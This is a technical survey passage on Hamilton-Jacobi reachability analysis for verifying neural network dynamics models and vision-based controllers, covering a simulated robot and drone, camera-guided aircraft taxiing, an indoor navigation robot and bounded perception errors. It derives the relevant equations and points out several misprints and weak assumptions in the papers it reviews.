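The cart examples assumed known dynamics and used a network only in the controller. In model-based reinforcement learning, one network learns the dynamics from recorded data, predicting how each action changes the state, and a second network, the policy, learns to choose actions using those predictions. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, applied Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to such pairs of networks for a simulated ground robot and a simulated drone. To their knowledge, nobody had computed a backward reachable tube over a neural network before.

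Reachability had been used with learned models before Gupta and Hwang's work. A survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, lists work by Akametalu and others from 2014 that treated the disturbance as an adversary in systems with up to four state variables. Akametalu's group modelled the dynamics with Gaussian processes, which provide an estimate of their own error, and looked for a safe controller. Gupta and Hwang took the controller as given and needed another source for the error bound because an ordinary network doesn't provide one.

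### Model error as the only input left to optimize

The learned model f̂(x, u) predicts the change in the state x under the action u. Gupta and Hwang set aside some of the recorded transitions for validation, compared the predicted changes with the observed ones, and derived a bound Dᵢ on the error in each state variable. The error d may then lie anywhere in a box, with each dᵢ between −Dᵢ and Dᵢ. They write the equation for an optimal controller first and then substitute u = π(x), which leaves the closed loop

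ẋ = f̂(x, π(x)) + d

with the model's error as its only free input. The error simply adds to the motion, so for a failure set the Hamiltonian has the closed form from the first section:

H_π = ∇V·f̂(x, π(x)) − Σᵢ |pᵢ|Dᵢ

Here pᵢ is the slope of V in the i-th state variable. Each error component affects only its own product pᵢdᵢ, so the worst case is dᵢ = −Dᵢ where pᵢ is positive and dᵢ = Dᵢ where it is negative. Neither network changes with time, so a solver can evaluate both once at each grid point and reuse the results at every time step.

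Gupta and Hwang assume that f̂ is Lipschitz and has bounded outputs. The bound L = L_x + L_u·L_π still applies to the closed loop, but L_x and L_u are now the Lipschitz constants of the learned model. If the model's error never exceeds D in size, Grönwall's inequality limits the distance between the true trajectory and the model's to D(exp(LT) − 1)/L after time T. A small model error can therefore lead to a large trajectory error if either the dynamics network or the policy network is steep.

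The model also predicts the change over one time step, while the equation uses its output as a rate. Suppose the true system follows ẋ = x and a step lasts 0.1 seconds. The state then changes by about 0.105x per step, which implies a rate of 1.05x, 5 percent too high. Validation does not reveal this error because it compares predicted changes with actual changes. The error should be smaller for the ground robot because its action sets the velocity directly, so the velocity stays constant as long as the action does.

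### The direction of the worst-case error

In Gupta and Hwang's derivation, the target is a goal for the robot to reach. The adversarial error keeps the robot away from the target by maximizing the Hamiltonian, so the sum Σᵢ |pᵢ|Dᵢ enters with a plus sign. When the target is an obstacle, the error pushes the robot toward it, and the sign must be minus. Bansal and colleagues give the same rule for the disturbance. Gupta and Hwang mention the reversal just after their final equation but don't print the reversed version.

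Using the printed equation for an obstacle gives a tube that is too small. In example 1, where the disturbance can add up to 0.1 m/s, the correct boundary is at about −0.389. With the plus sign, the disturbance slows the cart and the boundary moves to about −0.228. Carts that start between the two boundaries would be classified as safe even though the disturbance can drive them into the failure set.

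The paper's definitions of the tubes have a similar problem, because they include only states that the loop reaches for all errors in the box. A safety check needs the states that the loop reaches for at least one error. Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* defines tubes this way for a worst-case input. For example, a cart that starts at 0 with a speed between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s can travel up to 1.1 metres in one second. Read literally, "for all" leaves only the positions up to 0.9 metres, so the tube would miss an obstacle at 1 metre.

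### From a forward tube to a backward tube

Gupta and Hwang first compute a forward reachable tube, which contains every state that the loop can visit within the horizon from a given set of starting states. If this tube touches no obstacle, the policy is safe for the whole starting set and the analysis stops. If it does, they compute backward reachable tubes from the obstacles. The starting states inside those tubes are unsafe, and the rest are safe.

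A forward tube alone does not show which starting positions are unsafe. In Example 1, suppose the cart starts anywhere between −0.5 and −0.35, with the same disturbance. The forward tube extends to about 1.08, past the failure set's edge at 1, so the policy can fail from some positions in this interval. The backward tube's boundary is at −0.389, which shows that the positions below it, about three quarters of the interval, are safe.

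A forward tube has a Hamilton-Jacobi equation of its own. Let l₀(x) be zero or negative exactly on the starting set, and let W(x, t) be the smallest value of l₀ among the starting states from which some error signal leads to x by time t. A loop that is now at x was at about x − ε(f̂ + d) a short time ε ago. Expanding W to first order, as in the backward case, gives

∂W/∂t + max{ 0, max over d of ∇W·(f̂(x, π(x)) + d) } = 0, with W(x, 0) = l₀(x)

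The states with W ≤ 0 form the tube. The computation starts at time 0 and runs forward, and the outer maximum keeps W from rising, so a state that has entered the tube stays in it. The inner maximum equals ∇W·f̂ + Σᵢ |∂W/∂xᵢ|Dᵢ, so in this equation the plus sign is correct for a safety check. Mitchell shows that existing software can also compute the forward tube, because it is the backward tube of the time-reversed system ẋ = −f, with the starting set as the target.

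Mitchell also proves that, with a worst-case input, the forward tube meets the failure set exactly when the backward tube meets the starting set. In theory, the backward tube alone would have answered both of Gupta and Hwang's questions. In numerical work, a forward tube may still be more reliable. If the loop pulls neighbouring trajectories together at a rate k, the backward tube's V flattens by a factor of exp(ks) over a time s, and a small numerical error in V shifts the boundary by exp(ks) times as much. Mitchell's example is an electronic toggle circuit in which backward errors could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more, while forward errors die out. A policy that steers a wide range of starting states toward one small goal also pulls trajectories together, though far less strongly.

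### Results for the robot and the drone

The ground robot's state is its position (x, y), and its action is a speed and a direction. It starts within 0.7 units of the origin and must reach a circle of radius 0.5 around (6.0, 4.5) without hitting either of two rectangular obstacles. Gupta and Hwang trained three models of its motion, on 300, 600 and 1,000 samples. They trained a policy with each model and saved it after 100, 300 and 600 episodes, giving nine policies. The error bounds were ±3 standard deviations of the validation error. For the x coordinate, the standard deviation fell from 0.00114 with 300 samples to 0.00031 with 1,000.

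All nine policies were unsafe. Each forward tube avoided the obstacle centred at (1.5, 4.5) but intersected the one at (4.0, 1.5), even though the training cost penalized collisions. Because the robot was simulated, Gupta and Hwang could compute forward tubes with the true dynamics, and these also showed that all nine policies were unsafe. They then used backward tubes to identify the safe starting positions. When checked against randomly sampled trajectories, these results were most accurate for the 300-sample model and slightly inaccurate for most of the others. The method correctly found that one policy trained with the 1,000-sample model had no safe starting position.

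The fraction of safe starting positions showed no consistent trend as the model got more samples or the policy got more training episodes. The model's error in x fell almost fourfold without a matching gain in safety, so prediction accuracy probably didn't limit these policies. Gupta and Hwang suggest other causes, such as poorly chosen training settings and optimization that gets stuck in a local minimum. But the experiment had only one policy for each combination of samples and episodes, too few to separate the effect of training from chance. The results are stronger evidence for checking a policy after every round of training than for concluding that training doesn't help.

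The drone's state is its position in three dimensions, and its action sets speed, heading and pitch. The drone takes off from a box around the origin and flies toward a box around (3.8, 4.5, 4.5), past two cylinders of radius 0.5 and height 6. Gupta and Hwang tested one policy with one model, trained on 1,000 samples. The forward tube intersected one cylinder but not the other. The safe starting set from the backward tube was smaller than the set found by sampling, as it should be if the model error pushes the drone toward the obstacle. The sampled set is an imperfect reference because a finite number of random trajectories can miss a rare collision.

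### "Exact" tubes and ±3σ bounds

Gupta and Hwang's computed tubes are approximate, although they call them exact in contrast to verifiers that enclose reachable sets in convex polyhedra and accumulate error from layer to layer. The zero level of V can take any shape, including a non-convex one, but a grid holds V at finitely many points and the solver approximates the slopes between them. The computed boundary therefore approaches the true one only as the grid gets finer. The robot and drone have two and three state variables, which allows a fine grid. Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit of grid methods at about six state variables.

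In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, Vincent and Schwager (2022) compute sets that are exact in a stricter sense. Their algorithm moves from one affine region of a ReLU network to the next and solves linear programs to find each region's borders. Within a region the network is an affine map, so the states that it maps into a given polyhedron also form a polyhedron, which the algorithm can compute without a grid. They applied it to a learned oscillator model and to an aircraft taxiing loop with about 100,000 regions. The algorithm works in discrete time, so it uses a one-step model as trained, without the mismatch between steps and rates. However, it accepts only ReLU networks, while Gupta and Hwang's method also handles smooth activations such as tanh.

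An exact tube of the learned model guarantees something about the real robot only if the real error stays inside the box. If the errors are normally distributed, ±3σ covers 99.7 percent of cases in each component. Over 100 steps with two independent components each, there is about a 42 percent chance that at least one error leaves the box. If the distribution is unknown, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at least 89 percent of cases are covered per component. The standard deviation measures spread around the mean, so it would not reflect a constant bias in the model.

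Leaving the box once does not necessarily cause a collision, and the box is very cautious about how errors accumulate. For the 300-sample model, the worst-case error in x adds up to 0.34 units over 100 steps if the loop neither amplifies nor corrects it, whereas independent random errors would typically add up to about 0.011. But a network makes the same error each time it receives the same state and action, so its errors can push in one direction for many steps. More seriously, the policy may visit states unlike those in the validation data, where σ could greatly underestimate the errors.

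Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, bound the error between data points as well. If the difference between the true and learned dynamics has Lipschitz constant L, no point in the region has a training point farther away than b, and the largest training error is e, then the error anywhere in the region is at most

ε = L·b + e

In their one-dimensional illustration, e is 0.116 and ε is 0.186, so more than a third of the bound comes from the gaps between data points. The true dynamics are unknown, so L is unknown too. They estimate it from the steepest slopes among sampled pairs of points, using a statistical method that overestimates L with a chosen probability. That probability holds only in the limit of many samples, and the method requires deterministic dynamics.

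A designer could use this bound in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. With errors in a ball of radius ε instead of a box, the worst case subtracts ε‖∇V‖, where ‖∇V‖ is the length of the gradient. The designer would also have to add states outside the trusted region to the failure set, since the bound does not apply there.

### Later work on learned models in the loop

Most later work on learned models uses set propagation instead of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train policies together with proofs that they are safe over a finite horizon, and lengthen that horizon step by step during training. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) passes bounds through a neural model and a neural controller together, in continuous or discrete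 time. Its computation is differentiable, so training can adjust both networks to make the computed reachable sets smaller.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, replace bounds like ±3σ with conformal prediction. This method records the model's prediction errors on calibration trajectories and chooses a bound that the errors stay within on all but a chosen fraction of those trajectories. The errors on a new trajectory from the same distribution then stay within the bound with at least the corresponding probability, whatever the shape of the error distribution. Ma and colleagues use 1,000 calibration trajectories and allow 10 percent to exceed the bound. They measure the model's error t steps after the start, so the bound already includes accumulated error and the calculation needs no adversary at each step. *Conformalized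 Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) similarly calibrates the largest normalized error along each trajectory, without assuming the noise is bounded.

Ma and colleagues chose discrete-time forward reachability because Hamilton-Jacobi methods scale poorly and usually need known dynamics. One of their test systems has 72 dimensions, far too many for a grid. On a cart that balances a pole, the guaranteed probability that their policy stays safe remained high for at least 50 steps, while none of the competing methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps.

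These guarantees are weaker than the word "verified" may suggest. Ma and colleagues check 2,000 new starting states, and if a fraction q of them pass, their theorem bounds the probability of a safe run from below by

(q − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)))·(1 − α)·(1 − δ)

With their values N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is only about 83 percent even if every start passes. The theorem assumes 90 percent coverage from each fixed starting state, but standard conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states. A policy could therefore be much less safe from some starts than from others. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a set with the promised coverage can be far from the full reachable set. A backward tube shows which starting states are unsafe, if its error bound holds.

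Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, also treat model error as an adversary, but their model learns its internal state from camera images. They use conformal prediction to calibrate how far the adversary may shift the model's predictions, and they penalize shifts toward states unlike the training data. Without that limit, the adversary could choose physically impossible outcomes. For a simulated car with disturbances in its position, failures fell from 21.8 percent with a safety filter that took the model's predictions as correct to 2.1 percent with a filter built this way. On a real robot arm, failures fell from 44 to 13 percent. However, the method optimizes the action as well as the error, so a state rated safe may still be unsafe under a given policy.

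## Camera-guided taxiing and indoor navigation without a disturbance

Chakraborty and Bansal applied the advection form of the equation to two simulated loops whose controllers take their input from a camera. One loop steers an aircraft down a runway, and the other drives a wheeled robot through an office.

### One map from state to control

The image that a camera records depends on the state x and on the environment E, which includes the place, the time of day and the weather. Let S(x, E) be that image. A network C extracts a few numbers from it, and a control law P turns those numbers into a command. For a fixed environment, the three functions combine into one policy,

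π̂(x) = P(C(S(x, E)))

which maps a state to a command just as a controller without a camera does.

Nobody can write down S, since a formula would have to describe every painted line and shadow on the runway. The solver doesn't need one. Take a grid with one state variable and spacing Δx, and let fᵢ be the velocity of the closed loop at node i. If fᵢ is positive, the simplest scheme computes the value a short time ε earlier as

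Vᵢ(t − ε) = min{ lᵢ, Vᵢ(t) + ε·fᵢ·(Vᵢ₊₁(t) − Vᵢ(t))/Δx }

If fᵢ is negative, the scheme uses the neighbour on the other side. The controller affects this formula only through fᵢ, a single number per node. The scheme computes the slope of V from stored values of V and does not use the slope of π̂.

Chakraborty and Bansal therefore place a virtual camera at every grid node, render the image in a photorealistic simulator, run it through the network and store the resulting command. They can then solve the equation without rendering more images. They collect the images from nodes with V ≤ 0, which lead to failure, and search them for common features.

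### The taxiing aircraft and its controller

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B that taxis at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. Its controller goes back to earlier work on image-based taxiing, and Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the details. A network estimates the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline. The control law then sets the steering angle to −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂, where the hats mark the network's estimates. With y for the position along the runway, the closed loop is

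ṗ = v sin θ, ẏ = v cos θ, θ̇ = tan(−0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂)

The tangent comes from the geometry of steered wheels. A vehicle moving at speed v, with its front and back wheels a distance L apart, turns at the rate (v/L)·tan φ when its steering angle is φ. Here v is 5 m/s and L is 5 metres, so v/L is 1 per second.

The equations above follow Lin and colleagues. Chakraborty and Bansal print them with the sine and cosine swapped, which would make an aircraft pointing straight down the runway slide sideways at 5 m/s. The swap is probably a misprint that did not affect the computation, because the published tube for perfect perception is symmetric about the centreline and the swapped equations are not.

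The steering angle is in degrees, so the gain of 0.74 is in degrees per metre, which Lin and colleagues write as 0.013 radians per metre. If the gain were 0.74 radians per metre, the steering angle would reach 90 degrees only 2.1 metres from the centreline, and the turn rate would become infinite there.

With perfect perception, small deviations from the centreline shrink by a factor of e about every 4.5 seconds. The controller still cannot keep the aircraft on the runway from every starting state, because the runway ends 10 metres to either side of the centreline. An aircraft that starts 8 metres off the centreline and points 20 degrees outward drifts to about 9.4 metres and then turns back. If it points 28 degrees outward instead, it leaves the runway after about 1.4 seconds.

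The failure set is |p| ≥ 10. The grid has 101 nodes in each variable, about 1.03 million in total. It covers p from −11 to 11 metres, y from 100 to 250 metres and θ from −28 to 28 degrees, so neighbouring nodes are 22 centimetres, 1.5 metres and 0.56 degrees apart. Chakraborty and Bansal took the images from the X-Plane flight simulator, which also supplied the network's training images. Comparing the result with the tube for perfect perception separates the failures the network causes from those the steering law would cause anyway.

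### Failures on the runway

Most of the additional failures started near the edges of the runway. The network's errors were largest when the aircraft was close to an edge and faced away from the centreline, because the camera then saw little of the runway. The aircraft also had the least room to recover there.

The tube is larger on the right side of the runway than on the left, although the tube for perfect perception is symmetric. Chakraborty and Bansal attribute the asymmetry to the camera's position on the right wing, where it has a wider view of the runway when the aircraft is left of the centreline.

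The slice of the tube at y = 110 metres was unusually large on the right, and it revealed a more surprising failure. In a simulation from a state in that region, the aircraft left the runway. Images from the run showed a painted strip at the side of the runway, which the network had mistaken for the centreline. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the strip with a patch in the colour of the runway, the aircraft completed the taxi from the same starting state.

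They also computed a tube for nine in the evening. The bulge at 110 metres was smaller, and the aircraft succeeded from the state where it had failed in the morning. But darkness changes the whole image, so this alone doesn't show that the marking caused the failure. To test the marking, they blended its morning appearance into the night image at different strengths and left everything else unchanged. The network's error in p shrank as the marking became fainter. Along with the patch, this is good evidence that the marking caused the failure at that state.

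Taxiing at night was not safer everywhere. At 190 metres, the night tube was larger near the left edge because the centreline was no longer clearly visible in the camera image. From one state there, the aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning but left it at night. A test at a single position could have made either time of day look safer.

### Why solve an equation that simulation could answer

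Without a disturbance, simulation gives the same V as solving the equation, but it takes far longer because each run needs new images along the way. Chakraborty and Bansal needed about 6.5 hours for the whole taxiing analysis, mostly to render images and run the network. That is at most 23 milliseconds per node. One simulated run took 6 seconds on average, and they estimated that runs from the whole grid would take about 67.5 days.

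Their stated number of runs, 10⁵, does not fit this estimate. At 6 seconds each, those runs would take only about 7 days, while 67.5 days allow about 972,000 runs, close to the number of grid nodes. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) gives 10⁶ runs and about 70 days, so the exponent in the first paper is probably a misprint. If so, solving the equation was about 250 times faster than doing the runs for the same set of starting states.

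The saving comes from dynamic programming, which solves a problem by reusing the answers to smaller ones. With c = ε·fᵢ/Δx, the second entry in the scheme above can be rewritten as

(1 − c)·Vᵢ(t) + c·Vᵢ₊₁(t)

As long as ε is short enough to keep c at or below 1, this is V interpolated at the point that the system reaches from node i after time ε. The solver follows each trajectory for only one short step and looks up the value it has already computed for the rest. Separate simulations repeatedly pass through the same parts of the runway and render nearly the same images. On the taxiing grid, the simplest scheme takes roughly 400 steps to cover eight seconds, and every step uses the same million stored commands. Solving the equation also takes little time compared with rendering. Lin and colleagues solved it on a grid of the same size in two seconds or less, using a formula for the controller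 instead of images.

But stored commands could speed up simulation too. One could simulate from every node by interpolating between the stored commands, without rendering new images. Chakraborty and Bansal compared their method only with simulations that keep rendering, so their figures measure the benefit of reusing images rather than of solving the partial differential equation. The comparison also leaves out an advantage of the slower simulations, which query the real network at each state they visit instead of approximating its output between nodes.

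If the goal is to find a single failure, random simulation takes even less computation. A random search needed 145 runs on average to find the runway-marking failure once, or about 15 minutes at 6 seconds per run. Chakraborty and Bansal present the 145 runs as evidence that such failures are hard to find, and the number would grow for rarer failures or larger state spaces. For this aircraft, the stronger argument for the tube is that it shows the whole region from which the marking causes a failure, and how that region changes between morning and night.

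### An indoor robot with five state variables

The robot's controller comes from *Combining Optimal Control and Learning for Visual Navigation in Novel Environments* (Bansal, Tolani and colleagues, 2019). Its network is based on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. It receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the robot's speed and turn rate, and the position of the goal. It then predicts a waypoint, an intermediate position for the robot to head for, and a planner fits a smooth path to that waypoint. In the original simulations, the robot reached about 81 percent of 185 goals in a building absent from its training data. This success rate doesn't show which starting states lead to failure.

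Chakraborty and Bansal describe the robot by its position, heading, speed and turn rate, and its commands are linear and angular acceleration. Because the robot must reach a goal as well as avoid obstacles, they compute a reach-avoid set, the states from which it gets within 0.3 metres of the goal without hitting anything. They count every other state as unsafe, including those from which the robot avoids a collision but doesn't arrive in time.

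They did not compute a set for perfect perception, reasoning that the robot is fully controllable and so a perfect controller would succeed from every state outside the obstacles. This cannot be quite right for a robot with limited acceleration, since a robot already moving toward a wall needs some distance to stop.

The grid has 51 × 51 × 21 × 21 × 21 nodes, about 24 million. The computation took about 6.5 days. Rendering images and querying the network took 6 of those days, or about 22 milliseconds per node, almost the same as for the aircraft. At 40 seconds per run, simulating from every node would have taken about 30 years, although this estimate is based on only ten runs.

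The reach-avoid set led Chakraborty and Bansal to several kinds of failure:

- Close to furniture, the predicted path led around the obstacle but did not turn sharply enough, and the robot hit a table corner or the legs of a chair. When they moved the starting position back from the chairs, the camera had a clearer view and the robot reached its goal.
- The robot tried to drive through gaps too narrow for its base, which has a radius of 0.2 metres. It also had trouble with some gaps that were wide enough. Chakraborty and Bansal suggest adding depth estimates to the input.
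- In one hallway, the network placed waypoints inside a wall, even though the robot only had to continue straight ahead. After they recoloured the wall to match another one, the network placed its waypoint on the floor.
- The robot drove into a glass door, through which the network could see the floor beyond.

The recoloured wall, like the runway marking, directly tests a suspected cause. The explanation for the narrow gaps is only a hypothesis, because the network was not retrained with depth estimates.

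The computed set also describes a robot that replans more often than the original one. In the 2019 experiments, the robot followed each plan for up to 1.5 seconds before taking the next image. The grid stores one command for each state, as if the robot took a new image and made a new plan at every instant. Near an obstacle, where the view changes quickly, the modeled robot could behave differently from the original.

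### One environment and one image per state

Each of these tubes holds for only one environment, so the morning tube does not apply to the evening, another runway or a newly painted line. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) therefore computes twelve tubes, one for each combination of two times of day, two cloud conditions and three runways.

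Even within one environment, the method assumes that a state always produces the same image. Sensor noise, a wet patch or a passing vehicle would change the image at a given state, and the equation has no disturbance term to represent that variation. The method also samples the policy only at the nodes. A network's output can change abruptly when a marking enters the image, and this may happen between two nodes, which are 1.5 metres apart along the runway. The computed tubes are therefore approximations, as Chakraborty and Bansal acknowledge, and they do not prove that a state outside them is safe.

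The values near the far end of the grid also depend partly on how the solver treats the grid's edge. Gupta and colleagues used a horizon of eight seconds, in which the aircraft covers up to 40 metres. From most starting positions beyond 210 metres, it therefore passes the end of the sampled stretch at 250 metres, and the grid holds no commands beyond that point.

Katz and colleagues instead model the camera by training a generative network to produce runway images from the aircraft's state and two extra inputs meant to capture how images at the same state differ. Joining this generator to the controller gives one network with a few inputs, whose output a verifier can bound over a whole cell of states and a range of the extra inputs. They prove that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting states.

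That proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it is consistent with the failures that Chakraborty and Bansal found. The generator's training images came from a 200-metre stretch that starts about 300 metres down the runway, so they probably did not include the marking near 110 metres. The grid method uses the simulator's own images rather than the generator's imitations, but it checks only one image per state, and only at nodes, so it misses the variation in images and the space between nodes that the generator covers.

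Newer generators imitate the camera more closely. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replaced the abstract extra inputs with physical quantities such as lighting. Their model has about as many parameters as the verified generator from Katz and colleagues, but its error on new taxiing images was about a fifth lower. They point out that a proof still applies only to the system in which the generator replaces the camera.

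### A value function with the environment as an input

Computing a new tube for every environment soon takes a lot of computing time. In their 2024 study, Chakraborty and colleagues instead made the time of day (morning, evening or night) and the cloud cover (clear or overcast) inputs of V. On a grid, this would add two dimensions to the aircraft's three. They used DeepReach, a method that represents V with a neural network and trains it to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states and to equal l at the end of the horizon. The training uses the controller's command only at the sampled states, so, like the grid solver, it works without a formula for the camera.

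They used about a million samples and a horizon of ten seconds. The computation took about 15 hours, only 2 of them for training, and they estimate that a grid with the same five dimensions would have taken about 19 hours. The gain is modest because rendering takes most of the time in both cases. A single network for all five runways trained unstably, so they trained one per runway.

The learned tubes contained the same failures as the earlier ones, including those caused by the marking that misled the network in the morning. Neither the aircraft's evening shadow nor clouds had much effect. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the small effect of clouds to a filter that averages and shrinks each image before the network uses it, which removes most of the difference between a clear and an overcast sky.

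A learned V has no error bound, which is more worrying when one network is used for many environments. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) studies networks that cover many obstacle layouts. It warns that their errors can fall on either side of the safety boundary, so that in rare layouts the network marks unsafe states as safe. It also proves that, when the control is free, a function can satisfy the equation almost everywhere and still be too large, which makes states look safer than they are.

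That second problem comes from the maximum over the control, so it should disappear when the policy is fixed and there is no disturbance. If the closed loop is Lipschitz, the equation determines V along almost every trajectory. Any Lipschitz function that has the right final values and satisfies the equation almost everywhere therefore equals V. But a network trained to approximate V satisfies the equation only approximately, and the resulting errors can still make unsafe states appear safe.

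### Uses of the computed tubes

The follow-up studies used the tubes mainly to label images. An image counts as unsafe if the aircraft's state lies inside the tube, and a classifier trained on these labels can warn of failures during operation, when the state is unknown. Gupta and colleagues trained such a classifier on 240,000 images. They also tried labelling images by the size of the taxiing network's error, but some of these labels were wrong. At some states the aircraft recovered from a large error, while at others a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway. Labels based on disagreement among five separately trained networks had similar problems, since all five were sometimes confidently wrong.

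In the 2024 study, Chakraborty and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the classifier's threshold so that it should catch 99.5 percent of unsafe images. The guarantee does not cover evening images, which were absent from the training and calibration data. The classifier caught 99.2 percent of the unsafe evening images on average, up from 98.0 percent at the usual threshold of one half. However, the new threshold lowered the share of all images it classified correctly from 94.3 to 89.8 percent. At San Francisco, an airport missing from the training data, that share was only about 71 percent, so many of the warnings there were false alarms. The correct labels for these tests also came from the tube, so the figures do not account for the tube's own errors.

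A warning is useful only if the aircraft can respond. In one test, each flagged image lowered the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s, and the unsafe share of the state space fell from 25.75 to 14.83 percent. This drop may overstate the benefit. The system processes 25 images per second, so stopping the aircraft takes 20 seconds of continuous warnings. The analysis covers only 10 seconds, so some of the prevented failures may only have been delayed. The printed equations also do not reduce the turn rate as the aircraft slows down. A real aircraft with a given steering angle turns more slowly at lower speed, so it would gain less room than the equations predict.

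Chakraborty and colleagues also used the tubes to collect training data for improving the controller. They labelled failure images from one runway with the correct position and heading, added them to the taxiing network's original data, and continued its training. The tube's volume shrank by 20 percent. On a runway in Atlanta that had contributed no failure images, the network's prediction error fell by 10 percent, but the retrained controller did worse than the original from some starting states. Lower average error therefore doesn't guarantee that previously safe states remain safe.

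## Taxiing and a lunar rover under bounded perception error

The camera studies assumed that each state produces a single image and therefore a single command. Lin and colleagues instead let an adversary choose the estimation error at every instant, within fixed bounds. They apply this method, RoVer-CoRe, to the same taxiing aircraft and to a simulated lunar rover.

### An error inside the controller

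The policy now receives x + e instead of x, where each component of the error e lies between −ēᵢ and ēᵢ. Any estimator fits this description if the bounds are wide enough, so the method needs no model of the camera. The Hamiltonian becomes

H_π = min over d and e of ∇V·f(x, π(x + e), d)

This minimization is generally non-convex because e passes through the neural network controller, whose output can rise and fall several times across the box of allowed errors. Gradient descent can therefore stop at a local minimum. This would make the computed Hamiltonian too high and the tube too small, so unsafe states would look safe.

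If the controller is a simple formula or a finite table, Lin and colleagues find the minimum exactly. Otherwise, they compute a lower bound on the minimum and use it to solve the equation.

### Exact minimization for the taxiing aircraft

The aircraft's steering law is simple enough for the exact method. With V_p, V_y and V_θ for the slopes of V in the three state variables, the Hamiltonian is

H_π = V_p·v sin θ + V_y·v cos θ + min over e of V_θ·tan(a(p + e_p) + b(θ + e_θ))

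where a = −0.013 per metre and b = −0.44. The tangent increases with its argument at the angles that occur here, so the minimum lies at one end of the argument's range. If V_θ is positive, the argument should be as small as possible, and because a and b are negative, both errors take their largest positive values. If V_θ is negative, both take their largest negative values. Either way, the last term equals

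V_θ·tan(ap + bθ − sign(V_θ)·ρ), with ρ = |a|ē_p + |b|ē_θ

The paper has a sine where the sign function belongs, probably because of a misprint. Using sine would give smaller errors than the bounds allow, so the computed tube would be too small.

The two errors therefore act together as one steering error of size ρ, in which a metre of position error has the same effect as 1.7 degrees of heading error. If both errors stay at their bounds, the aircraft settles where the steering command is zero, at a distance ē_p + (b/a)ē_θ from the centreline. The ratio b/a is about 34 metres per radian, or 0.59 metres per degree. By this rough hand calculation, an aircraft that starts on the centreline should leave the runway once ē_p in metres plus 0.59 times ē_θ in degrees reaches about 10. Errors that switch direction at the worst moments push the aircraft only about one percent farther, because the loop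 damps swings quickly.

Lin and colleagues solved the equation over a 20-second horizon, with 101 grid nodes per variable, as in the camera study. They set ē_p and ē_θ from the network's errors on test images and widened the bounds step by step to cover more of those errors. An aircraft that starts on the centreline pointing straight ahead remains safe until the bounds cover 99.68 percent of the test errors.

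Nothing in this version of the problem, including the steering law, the error bounds and the failure set, depends on y, the position along the runway, so a grid in p and θ alone would give the same tube. A uniform error bound covers many images per state, but the resulting tube, unlike those in the camera study, can't show where on the runway the network fails.

Each solution takes at most two seconds on a GPU, so a designer can test 1,000 pairs of gains in about half an hour. Lin and colleagues mapped the value at the starting state over a range of gains a and b, using bounds that covered 99.7 percent of the test errors. With these bounds, the original gains were narrowly unsafe, while other gains kept the aircraft on the runway.

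They also looked at why some gains failed. A large position gain made the controller overcorrect when the estimated distance from the centreline was wrong. A large heading gain let the aircraft drift off the runway while the estimates showed it as aligned. This second failure is explained by the settling distance above, which grows with b/a. Increasing |a| reduces this distance, but it also lowers the damping ratio of the linearized loop, |b|/(2√(v|a|)), which is 0.86 for the original gains. With less damping, errors that alternate in direction can build up an oscillation.

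Such a search assumes that the error bounds still hold for the new controller. But new gains take the aircraft through different states, and errors in the camera study were larger near the runway's edges. The designer should therefore measure the errors again on images from runs with the chosen controller.

### Bounding the commands instead of the errors

For a larger network, exact minimization over e is usually out of reach. Let U(x) be a box of commands that contains π(x + e) for every allowed error. Lin and colleagues then search this box instead of the error box:

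H_low = min over d, and over u in U(x), of ∇V·f(x, u, d) ≤ H_π

The inequality holds because every command that an error can cause lies in U(x). The minimization no longer involves the network and is as easy as in the standard problem, although the adversary now chooses the control. If the control enters the dynamics linearly, the worst command is at a corner of the box, and the signs of Bᵀ∇V determine which one.

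A lower Hamiltonian is safe to use because it can only enlarge the tube. Let V_low be the solution of the equation with H_low, and follow any trajectory ξ of the real closed loop, under any disturbance and any allowed error. Where V_low is smooth, it changes along ξ at the rate

∂V_low/∂t + ∇V_low·f(ξ, π(ξ + e), d) ≥ ∂V_low/∂t + H_low ≥ 0

The first inequality holds because the command π(ξ + e) lies in U(ξ). The second is part of the equation that V_low solves. V_low therefore never falls along the trajectory. The same equation keeps V_low at or below l, so for every later time τ in the horizon

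V_low(x, t) ≤ V_low(ξ(τ), τ) ≤ l(ξ(τ))

V_low is therefore no larger than the closest approach of any trajectory from x, so V_low ≤ V. At any state in the true tube, V ≤ 0, so V_low ≤ 0 and the computed tube also contains that state.

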